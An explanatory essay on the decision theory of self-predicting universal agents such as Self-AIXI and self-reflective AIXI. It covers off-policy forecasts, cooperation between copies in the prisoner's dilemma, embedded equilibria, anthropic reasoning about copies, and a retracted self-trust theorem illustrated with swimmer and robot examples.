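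*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classes Self-AIXI as an agent that has a model of itself but doesn't consider itself part of its environment. Wyeth's argument is consistent with this as a description of how the agent starts, but it shows that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't part of the world.

But two priors that agree up to a constant factor on whole histories can still disagree widely on a single forecast. The forecast of a percept given an action is a ratio of two history probabilities, and if each may be off by a factor as large as 2^80, the ratio could be almost anything. Both agents' forecasts converge to the truth along the actual history, but for actions that an agent never takes, the two priors can keep giving different forecasts, and the agents can then choose differently.

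### When the agent reads its own source code

A self-predicting agent could observe its own source code. It might then become certain of what it will do, and the value it assigns to any other action would seem to be conditional on something impossible. Christiano's proposal for reasoning about the oracle under logical uncertainty had the same problem.

Wyeth answers that ξ never gives a finite history probability zero, so the agent never has to divide by zero. One of ξ's hypotheses is a fair coin, so ξ gives every n-bit string at least a constant fraction of the coin's probability, 2^−n.

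Kusum's bound implies a much higher floor. Consider the hypothesis that everything goes as ξ forecasts, except that the agent takes action 1 at step n. Describing this hypothesis takes little more than describing n, which takes about 30 bits if n is near a million. The hypothesis agrees exactly with ξ until step n, so ξ must assign action 1 at that step a probability of at least about 2^−(30 + C), even if the agent has just read that its program will output 0. But the hypothesis adds nothing to the forecast of what would happen next, because it repeats ξ's forecasts after step n.

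An example shows how little those forecasts may rest on. Suppose the agent's leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.999999 and is entirely correct. Under this hypothesis the agent takes action 0, which pays 0.5. The program for the hypothesis also specifies that action 1 would pay 0.9, but gives action 1 a probability of 0. The remaining millionth of the weight is on hypotheses that give action 1 a probability of 1/2. Nine tenths of that millionth is on hypotheses where action 1 pays 0.2, and one tenth is on hypotheses where it pays 0.9. When the agent conditions on taking action 1, the leading hypothesis drops out, and the expected reward is

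0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0, as the leading hypothesis predicts. If the leftover hypotheses had favoured action 1, the agent would have taken it and refuted the leading hypothesis. An agent can stay confident that it will take an action only if its poorly supported forecasts do not make another action look better.

The remaining hypotheses may also be unrepresentative. If an agent knows that its program outputs 0, then taking action 1 is a sign that something has gone wrong, perhaps a flipped bit. In most of the remaining hypotheses, the agent may be damaged, so it may expect bad results from action 1 for reasons unrelated to the action.

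Self-AIXI avoids some of this because it doesn't change its beliefs about the environment when it considers an unlikely action. If almost all its weight were on an environment where action 1 yields a reward of 0.9, it would value action 1 at about 0.9 and take it. But keeping the two sets of beliefs separate can't make up for missing evidence. In the lever example, both kinds of agent could go on undervaluing the right lever.

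An agent learns to predict its own actions from experience, and reading its source code only speeds this up. If its policy never randomises and takes 200 bits to describe, including the constant, the probabilities that ξ gives to actions the agent doesn't take add up to at most about 139 over its whole life. Over the first 10,000 steps, that averages at most 1.4% per step. The better the agent predicts its own actions, the less support it has for its forecasts of what would happen if it acted differently. Wyeth lists the effect of driving action probabilities this close to zero as an open problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

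## What a self-predicting agent infers about its copies

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a self-predicting agent forecasts its own action together with its copy's. Before it chooses, it works out what each action would lead it to expect from the copy. Let d₁ be the probability that the copy defects given that the agent defects, and d₀ the probability that the copy defects given that the agent cooperates. With the payoff x − 10y, defecting has an expected value of 1 − 10d₁ and cooperating has an expected value of −10d₀. The agent therefore cooperates when

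d₁ − d₀ > 0.1.

For a causal agent the two probabilities are always equal, because it holds the copy's action fixed.

Suppose the agent gives probability c to the hypothesis that the two players always act alike, and probability 1 − c to the hypothesis that the other player acts independently and defects with probability s. If the agent's own action isn't evidence for either hypothesis over the other, then d₁ = c + (1 − c)s and d₀ = (1 − c)s. The difference is c for any s, so the agent cooperates whenever c is above 10%. For example, with c = 0.15 and s = 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of −7.65 and defecting −8.15.

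The threshold for c is the gain from defecting divided by the harm it does to the other player. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting gains a player 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 2, so c must exceed 1/2. If it reduced the other's payoff by 1,000 instead, c would only have to exceed 0.1%.

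### Where the link between copies comes from

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assign probabilities to universes, which are hypotheses about both the agent's own behaviour and everything outside it, including the other players. In a repeated game, each universe assigns every player a policy, and the players then choose independently given the moves so far, so no player's present move influences another's. An agent's move is evidence about another player's present move only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and its own move is evidence about that.

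Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. Each player defects with probability 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the agent defects, it is probably in the second universe, and the chance that its copy also defects is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent cooperates, the chance that its copy defects is 0.32. The difference of 0.36 is above 0.1, so the agent cooperates, even though the players choose independently in both universes.

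A causal agent could hold the same beliefs and still defect. It would update them on what it observes but not on the action it is considering, so it would give the copy a 0.5 probability of cooperating whichever action it considered. The paper uses the evidential rule because it allows kinds of cooperation that the causal rule doesn't, and because it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions.

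The paper measures the strength of the link by the degree of functional similarity. Let w(π, ν) be the prior weight of the universe that combines the agent's policy π with the environment ν, which contains the other players. Let w(π) be the total weight of all universes with that policy, and w(ν) the total weight of all universes with that environment. In bits, the degree of functional similarity is

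S = log₂( w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ).

S is positive when the agent considers the pairing more likely than it would be if the policy and the environment were independent. The average of S over all universes, weighted by the prior, is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

The players need very little similarity to reach the 10% threshold. Suppose each player either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability, and that c is exactly 0.1. Each of the two matching pairs has weight 0.275 instead of 0.25, so its S is about 0.14 bits. Each mismatched pair has weight 0.225, so its S is about −0.15 bits. The weighted average of S is about 0.007 bits. Any stronger link of this kind would make the agent cooperate.

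Despite its name, the measure doesn't require the players to be similar. A prior that paired every policy with opponents unlike it would also give some universes a high S. If S is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment, and it defects against its copy in a single round.

### Why a simplicity prior favours shared programs

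A world in which two players run the same program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they run different programs. Suppose the program takes 200 bits to describe and "use it for the other player too" takes another 10. The world with the shared program has a weight of about 2^−210, while a world with two particular unrelated 200-bit programs has a weight of about 2^−400.

But there are many possible unrelated programs, and their weights add up. If "a randomly drawn second program" takes no extra bits to specify as a general hypothesis, all the unrelated worlds together have a weight of about 2^−200, which is about 1,000 times the weight of the shared world. The agent may therefore start by assigning a probability of only about 0.1% to its opponent being a copy. This probability rises as evidence rules out most of the unrelated programs but remains consistent with the shared one.

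*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the Solomonoff prior always links policies to environments, for any universal machine used to define program length and any oracle the programs consult. For any number s, some policy and environment have a functional similarity above s. The proof constructs pairs that share a complicated subroutine, which take far fewer bits to describe together than separately. A further theorem extends this to other templates for building agents and environments, provided that the shared subroutine can be recovered from the behaviour of the whole. These theorems show that strongly linked pairs exist, but they don't show that an agent will assign more than 10% probability to the hypothesis that a particular opponent always acts as it does.

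### Copies that don't know they are copies

In the main worked example of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the present round. Each assigns prior probability α to its opponent being an exact copy, and the remaining 1 − α to the opponent's policy being a separate draw from the same prior as its own. All the policies are deterministic and both players break ties the same way, so they always make the same move.

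Let m be the prior probability that one randomly drawn policy would have made the moves that a player has made so far. If the players are copies, a single policy explains the moves of both, which has probability m. If they are unrelated, two separate policies must both fit, which has probability m². By Bayes' rule, the belief that the opponent is a copy becomes

c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

At the start, m is 1 and c equals α. As long as the moves keep matching, m never rises, so c never falls. The players cooperate once α exceeds m/(9 + m) with the payoff x − 10y, or m/(1 + m) with the paper's payoffs.

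Suppose α is 0.05, so both players defect in the first round. If 60% of the prior weight is on policies that would have defected in that round, c rises to 0.08, and they defect again. If 45% of the weight is on policies that would have defected in both rounds, c then rises to 0.105, and the players cooperate in the third round and every round after that.

The copies may also defect forever. If half the prior weight is on policies that always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.5. With the same α of 0.05, c never exceeds 0.095. The players' actions match in every round, but those of unrelated players would often match too, so the matches are only weak evidence that the players are copies.

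Complicated behaviour is much stronger evidence. If α is only 0.001 but the players have acted in the same way, one that only one policy in a million would have produced, c is about 0.999. If half of all policies would have acted that way, c is about 0.002. A simplicity prior therefore helps copies recognise each other only after they have matched in a way that unrelated programs would be unlikely to.

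A player that imitates the agent and then defects can exploit it only once. When the agent cooperates against a defector, it gets −10 instead of −9, but the mismatch proves that the opponent isn't running the same deterministic policy. The agent then has c = 0 and defects from then on. NicerBot, by contrast, loses an average of ε per round against a player that always defects.

### Whether the link survives learning

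The agent's action is evidence about its copy's action because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and learning reduces that uncertainty. In the earlier example, suppose many rounds of play have raised the weight of the universe where each player defects with probability 0.2 to 99%. The copy's chance of defecting is now 0.223 if the agent defects and 0.202 if it cooperates. This difference of about 0.02 is too small to justify cooperating, so the agent defects. If the agent knew both players' odds exactly, the difference would be zero, because separate oracle calls are independent draws.

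As in the lever example, the agent's forecasts for both actions become accurate if its beliefs have a grain of truth and each action always has at least some fixed probability of occurring. The players in the true universe choose independently given the moves so far, so d₁ − d₀ approaches zero. An agent that cares only about the present round must therefore eventually choose to defect.

Independent faults would therefore end cooperation between copies. Suppose faults independently reverse each player's chosen move in 1% of rounds. If both kept choosing to cooperate, each would find that when it defected by accident, the other defected only about 1% of the time. It would learn that its own defection doesn't predict the other's, and both copies would eventually choose to defect. Cooperation could last if each fault reversed both players' moves at once, because one player's defection would then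 still predict the other's.

If nothing ever disturbs the copies, an agent can continue to treat its own action as evidence about its copy's. When two deterministic copies settle on cooperation, the probability each assigns to its own defection approaches zero. The agent calculates d₁ from the hypotheses that fit the whole history but have it defect now. A share c of their weight belongs to universes where the opponent is a copy, which would also defect. So d₁ is at least c, while d₀ approaches zero. The agent's prediction about what happens if it defects is off-policy, so experience never tests it.

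The agent therefore can't tell a real copy from an opponent that happens to behave the same way. Suppose α is 0.2 and the opponent is an unrelated program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates in the first round because c is already above 0.1. Their moves match in every round, so c never falls. The agent cooperates forever and gives up the extra 1 per round it could have gained by defecting. Its forecasts of what actually happens become perfect, but it never learns that this opponent would have cooperated even if the agent had defected.

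### Subjective and embedded equilibria

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two kinds of equilibrium for agents with linked beliefs. The two differ in where an agent gets its forecasts about actions it never takes.

A set of policies and beliefs is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions for every player:

- **Best response.** The player's policy has the highest expected reward when the player conditions its own beliefs on each action to forecast what would follow.
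- **Uncontradicted beliefs.** For every event in the history of play, the probability that the player's beliefs assign to it is within ε of the true one.

The beliefs must also give every finite history a positive probability, so that the player can condition on any action.

In the exact version, where ε is zero, accurate beliefs about a player that always cooperates give its defection probability 0, so conditioning on defection is undefined. The definition therefore treats the exact beliefs as the limit of a sequence of beliefs that give every history nonzero probability. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − η and both defect with probability η. For every η above 0, the copy is certain to defect if the agent does, and that forecast is retained as η shrinks to zero. The agent expects 0 from cooperating and −9 from defecting, so it cooperates.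 The participants in the 2015 Stanford workshop used a similar device for their evidential equilibrium.

An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with common knowledge. The players know one another's policies and the true environment. They also share a distribution q over universes, which represents what a designer or nature allows, such as a rule that all the players run the same program. The true universe must be among those allowed. If v gives the true probabilities, a player forecasts the result e of an action a after a history h as follows:

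- v(e | h, a), if the player reaches h and takes a with positive probability;
- q(e | h, a), otherwise.

The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response to these forecasts. When a player considers an action it never takes, it reasons that if it took that action, it would have to be in some other universe, and it uses q to work out which one.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this gives two conditions. Let q₁ be the copy's chance of defecting under q if the agent defects, and q₀ its chance of defecting if the agent cooperates. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if 0 ≥ 1 − 10q₁, or q₁ ≥ 0.1. Mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium if −9 ≥ −10q₀, or q₀ ≥ 0.9.

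If the copies always match under q, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and mutual defection is not. But cooperation can also be an equilibrium when q contains no link between the players. Suppose that under q the copy defects 95% of the time whatever the agent does. Both conditions hold, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. When the copies cooperate, each forecasts the result of cooperating from the other's true policy but the result of defecting from q. Each therefore expects the other to cooperate if it cooperates and probably defect if it defects, a link that comes entirely from combining the two sources.

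An agent that knows the payoffs can't cooperate in equilibrium while the other player certainly defects, whatever else it believes. Cooperating would give it −10, and defecting would give it at least −9.

Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a q that keeps the other players' policies fixed. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, because a player's beliefs can match v and q. But some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces, since players with private beliefs may disagree about what would follow an untaken action.

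### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The table lists the main convergence results in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for agents that plan over an unlimited future. Each result applies to agents whose beliefs have a grain of truth and give every finite history a nonzero probability.

| Setting | Further assumption | What the agents approach |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
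| Repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | All players start with the same beliefs over universes | Play that matches an embedded equilibrium |
| Unknown environment with private observations | None | A subjective equilibrium in which the players' private histories may be correlated |

For any ε > 0, the agents come within ε of the relevant equilibrium after some finite time with probability greater than 1 − ε. A reflective oracle provides the grain of truth that the third result needs.

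None of these theorems guarantees that copies will cooperate. Whether they do depends on the prior. In the worked example, copies with a high α end up cooperating and copies with a low α defect forever, and both outcomes satisfy the first two theorems.

In unknown environments, subjective equilibrium rules out even less. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its present policy would be disastrous, and so never learn that this is false. Even cooperating with a defector can be an equilibrium, because the agent may be wrong about the reward for defecting.

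In July 2025, Wyeth wrote that learning from its own actions should affect how an agent plays against its copies, but that he had not studied this yet. He suggested that such games would probably need a specially chosen cooperative oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which appeared later that year, studied play against copies, but its theorems apply to any reflective oracle rather than to a cooperative one in particular. In its worked example, the prior alone determines whether the copies cooperate, so choosing a different oracle wouldn't help copies with a low α. The choice of oracle could matter only where the same prior allows several consistent sets of answers.

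### The causal objection

A causal theorist can object that defecting yields 1 more in every universe the agent considers possible, because each universe fixes the odds that the copy cooperates this round before the agent moves. An agent that knew which universe it was in would therefore defect, whichever one it was. The evidential agent prefers to cooperate only because it assigns the universes different probabilities depending on which action it considers. On the causal view, defecting may reveal that the agent is in a universe where the copy is likely to defect, but it doesn't affect what the copy does this round.

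*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts that the dependence is informational and not causal. On the evidential view, the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and its action is evidence about that. If it ignored this evidence, it would give weight to cases it considers unlikely, in which it defects and its copy cooperates. The paper describes its agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in.

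When faults are independent, the evidential agent's forecasts agree with the causal agent's once it has learned from experience what follows each of its actions, and it defects too. The two rules can lead to different behaviour only while the agent is uncertain about its universe or has no experience of one of its actions.

An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can also cooperate because of a false belief. In another of the paper's examples, such an agent gives prior probability α to an environment that copies its move. If α is high enough, the agent cooperates because it thinks this will cause its opponent to cooperate. The opponent is actually a separate player, but nothing the agent observes contradicts its belief. To cooperate, it needs the same α as the agent that suspects it is facing a copy. The paper argues that simplicity supports a high α for two identical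 players, but that a high α is harder to justify for an environment that imitates the agent's moves.

### An oracle that answers questions about the predictor

A reflective oracle answers questions about any program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces a narrower oracle, which answers questions only about a single predictor called the reflective universal inductor. Each question has the form (b, p, h): after history h, does the predictor assign a probability greater than p to the next bit being b? The predictor is a simplicity-weighted average over programs that can consult this same oracle, so the oracle's answers must again be a fixed point. As before, the oracle may randomise when the probability is exactly p.

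Suppose a machine queries the oracle at every step about whether the predictor gives a 1 more than probability 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the machine outputs the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability, so the predictor incurs at least one bit of surprise. If the machine has a prior weight of 2^−30, the predictor's expected extra surprise can't exceed 30 bits in total. The forecast must therefore be exactly 1/2 at all but about 30 steps on average, and when it is exactly 1/2, the oracle can randomise its answer.

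The two oracles have different advantages:

- **Programs that never halt.** A reflective oracle assigns their missing probability to outputs arbitrarily. The new predictor leaves it out, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does.
- **Priors.** Agents that share a reflective oracle can have different priors. With the new oracle they must all use the same one, because every question is about the same predictor.
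- **Number of questions.** With the new oracle, a program must set a limit on its questions for each output bit before it asks the first one. A reflective oracle has no such limit.

The limit on questions prevents an agent from planning exactly over an unlimited future, so the paper's agents look a finite number of steps ahead and accept a small error when comparing actions. If they look further ahead over time while the error shrinks to zero, they also converge to an approximate equilibrium. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but not that it is unique.

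The new predictor is roughly halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction. Logical induction is a computable method that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It too needs a fixed point, because traders that can react to its forecasts must not be able to exploit them.

### Which copy am I?

It made no difference which twin the agent was, because the twins faced the same situation. When copies face different situations or appear in different numbers, an agent must also estimate which one it is. An agent with a simplicity prior includes its location in each hypothesis. A program that predicts the agent's observations must specify both a world and where in that world the observations come from, and both add to the program's length.

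In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one person, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, so nobody can see their own beard. Suppose it takes K bits to describe everything in the world except the coin toss, and one more bit to describe the result. After heads, it takes another bit to specify which room the observations come from.

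| Hypothesis | Bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | K + 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads, black beard | K + 2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, white beard | K + 2 | 1/4 |

In the dark, the agent gives tails a probability of 1/2. If the lights come on and it sees a black beard, the probability of tails rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The self-sampling assumption, a rule that keeps each world's probability fixed and divides it among the observers in that world, gives the same probabilities. The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers, so the probability of tails would be 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after the agent saw a black beard.

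Having more copies doesn't make a world more likely under the simplicity prior. If a world contains 1,024 equally accessible copies, it takes 10 bits to pick out one of them. Each copy therefore gets 1/1,024 of the world's weight, and together they have the same weight as one observer in an equally simple world with no copies.

However, the match with the self-sampling assumption is only approximate, because some locations may be easier to describe than others. Suppose the black-bearded person's room after heads needs no extra bits, while the other room needs five. Seeing a black beard would then leave the probability of tails at 1/2 instead of raising it to 2/3. The agent also counts only locations where the observations exactly match its own history, so it excludes a copy as soon as that copy sees something different. The calculation assumes that the shortest program describes a world first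 and then a location in it, which is plausible but unproven.

The agent's choice can also affect how likely it is to be a copy. Suppose pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1. If the original agent presses it, there is an even chance that a machine creates 20 copies, each in an identical room with identical memories, and that the original and all the copies lose 10. A copy that presses the button gets 1 but doesn't create any more copies. Assume that locating any copy takes as many bits as locating the original, and that the original is equally easy to locate whether or not the copies exist.

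This example assigns weight 1 to being the original when the machine works, and weight 1 to being the original when it doesn't. If the agents' program presses the button, the copies have a total weight of 20. If the program doesn't press it, copies exist only in worlds where something interfered with the original's choice. If describing that interference takes 10 more bits, the copies' total weight falls to about 0.02.

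For a causal agent with these weights, both choices are consistent:

- If the program presses, the agent is probably a copy, and a copy can't prevent its own creation. Pressing has an expected value of about −8.5, and not pressing about −9.1, so it presses.
- If the program doesn't press, the agent is almost certainly the original. Pressing has an expected value of about −4.0, and not pressing about −0.1, so it doesn't press.

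Whether the agent presses the button can depend on which reflective oracle it uses. An evidential agent that considers both kinds of program possible also treats its choice as evidence about whether it is a copy. Its expected utility is −8.5 for pressing and −0.1 for not pressing, so it does not press the button.

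## Whether an agent can count on its own later choices

An agent that predicts its copies also has to predict its own later choices. Many projects take several steps, and the first step may be useless or dangerous unless the agent completes the rest. A planner such as AIXI assumes it will carry out its plan, while a self-predicting agent only forecasts what it will do.

Suppose there are two steps and no uncertainty about the world, and u(a₁, a₂) is the payoff from taking action a₁ and then a₂. The two agents value the first action as follows:

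- planner: the maximum over a₂ of u(a₁, a₂);
- self-predicting agent: the sum over a₂ of P(a₂ | a₁) × u(a₁, a₂).

If the two agents agree about the world, the self-predicting agent never values a first step more than the planner does, because it averages over the choices it might make later, while the planner assumes the best one. It values the step less whenever it thinks it might choose badly later. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people are more like the self-predicting agent, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

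An evidential agent could also plan ahead by conditioning on a whole sequence of intended actions. But if it conditions on entering a room and then behaving properly, it ignores the chance that it will misbehave there, so it calculates the same value as the planner. Wyeth made self-reflective AIXI choose one step at a time partly to avoid assuming that the agent will control all its future actions.

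### When an agent is right to doubt itself

In the earlier example of the contaminated room, the self-predicting robot learns to stay outside and gets 0.7. The planner keeps going in and averages 0.6, because radiation makes it misbehave 40% of the time. It may learn from experience that spilling waste is bad, but it responds by planning not to spill any.

The robot replaces an older example by Nate Soares. In his Heating Up game, an agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation that lets it take all ten. A thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI couldn't handle this because it doesn't model itself as running on hardware. Wyeth thinks the example is weak, since a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own calculations would learn which of them led to lost prizes. In Wyeth's version,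 the heat makes the agent take actions it didn't intend, which AIXI wouldn't learn to predict.

Wyeth gives two sets of assumptions under which the self-predicting agent handles faults well. Both use a corruption function, which maps the action the agent selects to the action that actually occurs.

The first set of conditions requires that everything involved is an oracle machine and that every action keeps some minimum probability. These are the conditions that corrected the agent's estimate for the lever it never pulled. Under them, the agent learns the value of taking an action and then behaving as it really does, faults included. The correct value of entering is therefore 0.6 for the robot. It would be 1 only if the robot had full control of itself.

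The second set divides all situations into two kinds. In out-of-control situations, the agent's selection has no effect on what occurs, so every selection is equally good. In noisy situations, the selected action usually occurs, but a fault sometimes replaces it with another at random. With two actions, the chance of a fault must be below 1/2. If the better action is worth 1, the other 0, and the chance of a fault is 10%, selecting the better action yields 0.9 on average and selecting the other yields 0.1. If faults occurred 90% of the time, the agent would do better to select the worse action. The rule can't account for this, so it fails when a fault always swaps two actions.

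### When an agent is wrong to doubt itself

The swimmer example, which Wyeth credits to Diffractor, shows how predicting its own actions can leave an agent worse off. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0.

A planner intends to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. A self-predicting agent that gives itself a 30% chance of swimming after the jump values jumping at

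0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

which is less than 0.5, so it stays. If it were in the water, it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking and would certainly swim. But it never jumps, so, like the agent that always pulled the left lever, it never finds out that its estimate is wrong.

| Example | Chance of acting well, as the agent sees it | True chance | Result for a planner | Result for a self-predicting agent |
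|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the contaminated room | 0.6 | 0.6 | Enters, averages 0.6 | Stays out, gets 0.7 |
| Swimmer on the island | 0.3 | 1 | Jumps, gets 1 | Stays, gets 0.5 |

The self-predicting agent does the same calculation in both cases, even though the robot learned its 0.6 from experience and the swimmer's 0.3 comes from its prior.

Random faults would correct the swimmer's estimate that it would swim. Suppose that 1% of the time a fault makes it do the opposite of what it selects. Its 30% estimate comes from giving weight 0.3 to the hypothesis that it selects swimming once in the water and 0.7 to the hypothesis that it selects sinking. Sooner or later a fault makes it jump in, and it most probably swims across. That crossing raises the weight of the swimming hypothesis to about 0.98 and the value of jumping to about 0.97, so it jumps the next time it has the choice.

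Any Bayesian agent, including AIXI, can refuse to explore because it fears a trap. Wyeth finds the swimmer's case more jarring because the swimmer fears its own behaviour, and a designer could remove that fear by making the agent plan ahead. But the agent could not then reason about faults in its own actions. Wyeth concludes that some trade-off seems inherent.

Wyeth's earlier design with Hutter, now called hardened AIXI, appears to handle both examples. It works out which actions it should have selected in the past, and if what happened was different, it attributes the difference to the environment. If it can observe what it did, it learns that contaminated rooms turn 40% of good selections into bad behaviour, so it values entering at 0.6. It still plans its own selections, so it values jumping into the water at 1. But it doesn't treat its own action as evidence about the rest of the world,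 so it can't use that evidence when it plays against a copy.

### A theorem about self-trust

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own one-step rule. The argument is simple when the agent is completely certain. Suppose it is right about the environment and about what it would do in every situation, including those it never reaches. At the last step that matters, it takes the best action. One step earlier, it knows it will do this, so it values each action by the most reward that action could lead to, and again takes the best one. Repeating this reasoning back to the first step shows that the agent's first action is also the first action of the best plan. Rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so the argument can start from a late enough step even if the agent never stops acting.

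The theorem was meant to extend this to an agent with some doubt. Let ψ be the true environment, which must be deterministic, and let π be the agent's rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their weights add up to 1. The claim is that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if the agent's prior ξ satisfies

ξ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(h | ψ, π) for every history h,

then the agent's expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

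The proof has four steps:

1. Split the agent's beliefs into a share 1 − δ, in which the agent follows its rule in the true environment, and a share δ that could be anything. No reward is negative, so the second share can lower the value of an action by at most δ.
2. The rest of that value depends on the agent's own later choices. At the next step the agent will take the action it values most, so replace this choice with the truly best one and subtract another δ for the error.
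3. Repeat this for T steps, until the remaining rewards have a total weight below ε. The agent's value for an action is then at most ε + Tδ below the best that could follow from it.
4. Since the agent doesn't greatly overestimate any action either, each action it takes costs it very little. Add up these losses.

The proof would have required the agent to be almost certain of its own later choices. For example, if each reward counts 5% less than the one before and the agent may lose at most 0.1 in total, the constants in the proof require its doubt to stay below about three in a million for the first 60 steps.

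### Where the proof fails

Wyeth later added a notice that the theorem is broken. The error is in the second step, which requires the agent's values to be nearly right for every action it could take next. But the assumption about ξ constrains only histories that the agent's rule can produce. If the rule never takes some action, P(h | ψ, π) is 0 for every history h that contains it, and the inequality reduces to ξ(h) ≥ 0. The agent can therefore greatly undervalue that action. It can't keep avoiding an action that it overvalues, because a high enough value would make it take the action.

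In the swimmer example, suppose the agent puts 99% on the hypothesis that the islands are as described and that it follows its rule, and 1% on hypotheses in which it jumps half the time and, having jumped, swims 30% of the time. If its rule is to stay, the leading hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0. Conditioning on a jump therefore leaves only the other hypotheses, so the agent values jumping at 0.3 and stays. The value would still be 0.3 if the agent put 99.9999% on the leading hypothesis.

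But the agent's rule depends on the oracle's answers, and a different set of answers is also consistent. If the rule is to jump, the leading hypothesis survives the conditioning, and the value of jumping is

(0.99 + 0.005 × 0.3) / (0.99 + 0.005) ≈ 0.996.

The agent then jumps, as the hypothesis predicts. The oracle's answers determine which outcome occurs, and the agent can't select the better one, as in the game where twins score 1 for matching.

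With these numbers, jumping, which leads to the better outcome, is consistent if the swimmer assigns a probability above 1/6 to the hypothesis that it follows its rule. Staying is also consistent at any level of confidence short of certainty. That much self-trust would therefore be enough for the swimmer to jump if someone could choose the oracle, but if the oracle may be any reflective one, no level short of certainty guarantees that it jumps.

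This may be why Wyeth's notice, which says the theorem is probably not true as stated, suggests that cooperative oracles might repair it. A cooperative oracle should prefer jumping, because the agent gets 1 instead of 0.5. But under the definition in the 2017 posts, a player's objection to a change counts if the players who benefit depend on that player. Self-reflective AIXI predicts with an average over all oracle machines, so it seems to depend on every one of them, including a machine whose utility is the exact opposite of its own. That machine could object to the jump, just as the jailer could object to the prisoners' cooperation once a tiny bonus connected them.

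No repair of Wyeth's theorem appears to have been published. The titles of Wyeth's posts from June to August 2026 don't announce one.

A small amount of random behaviour would also help. If the swimmer's rule is to stay but it jumps by accident 0.3% of the time, conditioning on a jump no longer rules out the leading hypothesis. Jumping is then worth about 0.56, so the agent jumps deliberately. The more the agent trusts itself, the fewer accidents it needs. With 99% self-trust it needs accidents on about 0.2% of steps, and with 99.9999% on about one step in five million.

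### The same assumption in Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, but it has the same problem. Suppose it knows the environment and assigns 99% probability to the policy it actually follows, which stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water. When the agent considers jumping, it updates its beliefs about its policy as if it had jumped, which rules out the policy it actually follows. The value it calculates for jumping is again 0.3.

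Without that update, the value would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993, and the agent would jump. So the omission that Wyeth and colleagues regard as a mistake in the 2023 paper would have saved the swimmer. However, an agent that doesn't update on its present action also ignores real warnings, such as an action that indicates a fault has already affected it.

Catt and colleagues avoid the problem with an assumption that they call "sensible off-policy" and Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Define the agent's shortfall as the difference between the best reward it could expect from now on and the reward it would get by following some policy. The assumption is that, on average over late histories,

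shortfall after the worst next action ≤ (1 + α) × shortfall after the action it takes.

If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, 1 + α must be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the shortfall after the worst action can be at most about 5% larger.

Under this assumption, a guarantee about single steps extends to the whole future. If the agent could gain less than β on average by improving only its next action, its total shortfall is below β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). With β = 0.001, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.02, the total is below about 0.032.

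The proof that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's relies on this bound holding for the behaviour the agent predicts of itself. The swimmer violates this assumption. If we treat the payoffs as continuing rewards and ignore the crossing time, then after staying the agent could still get 1 but predicts it will get 0.5, a shortfall of 0.5. After jumping, it could get 1 but predicts it will get 0.3, a shortfall of 0.7. That is 40% larger than the shortfall after staying, well over the 5% limit.

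Catt and colleagues call the condition plausible and conjecture that it holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic environment classes. Wyeth calls it inscrutable and says it "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it amounts to knowing that you will swim before you have ever jumped. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

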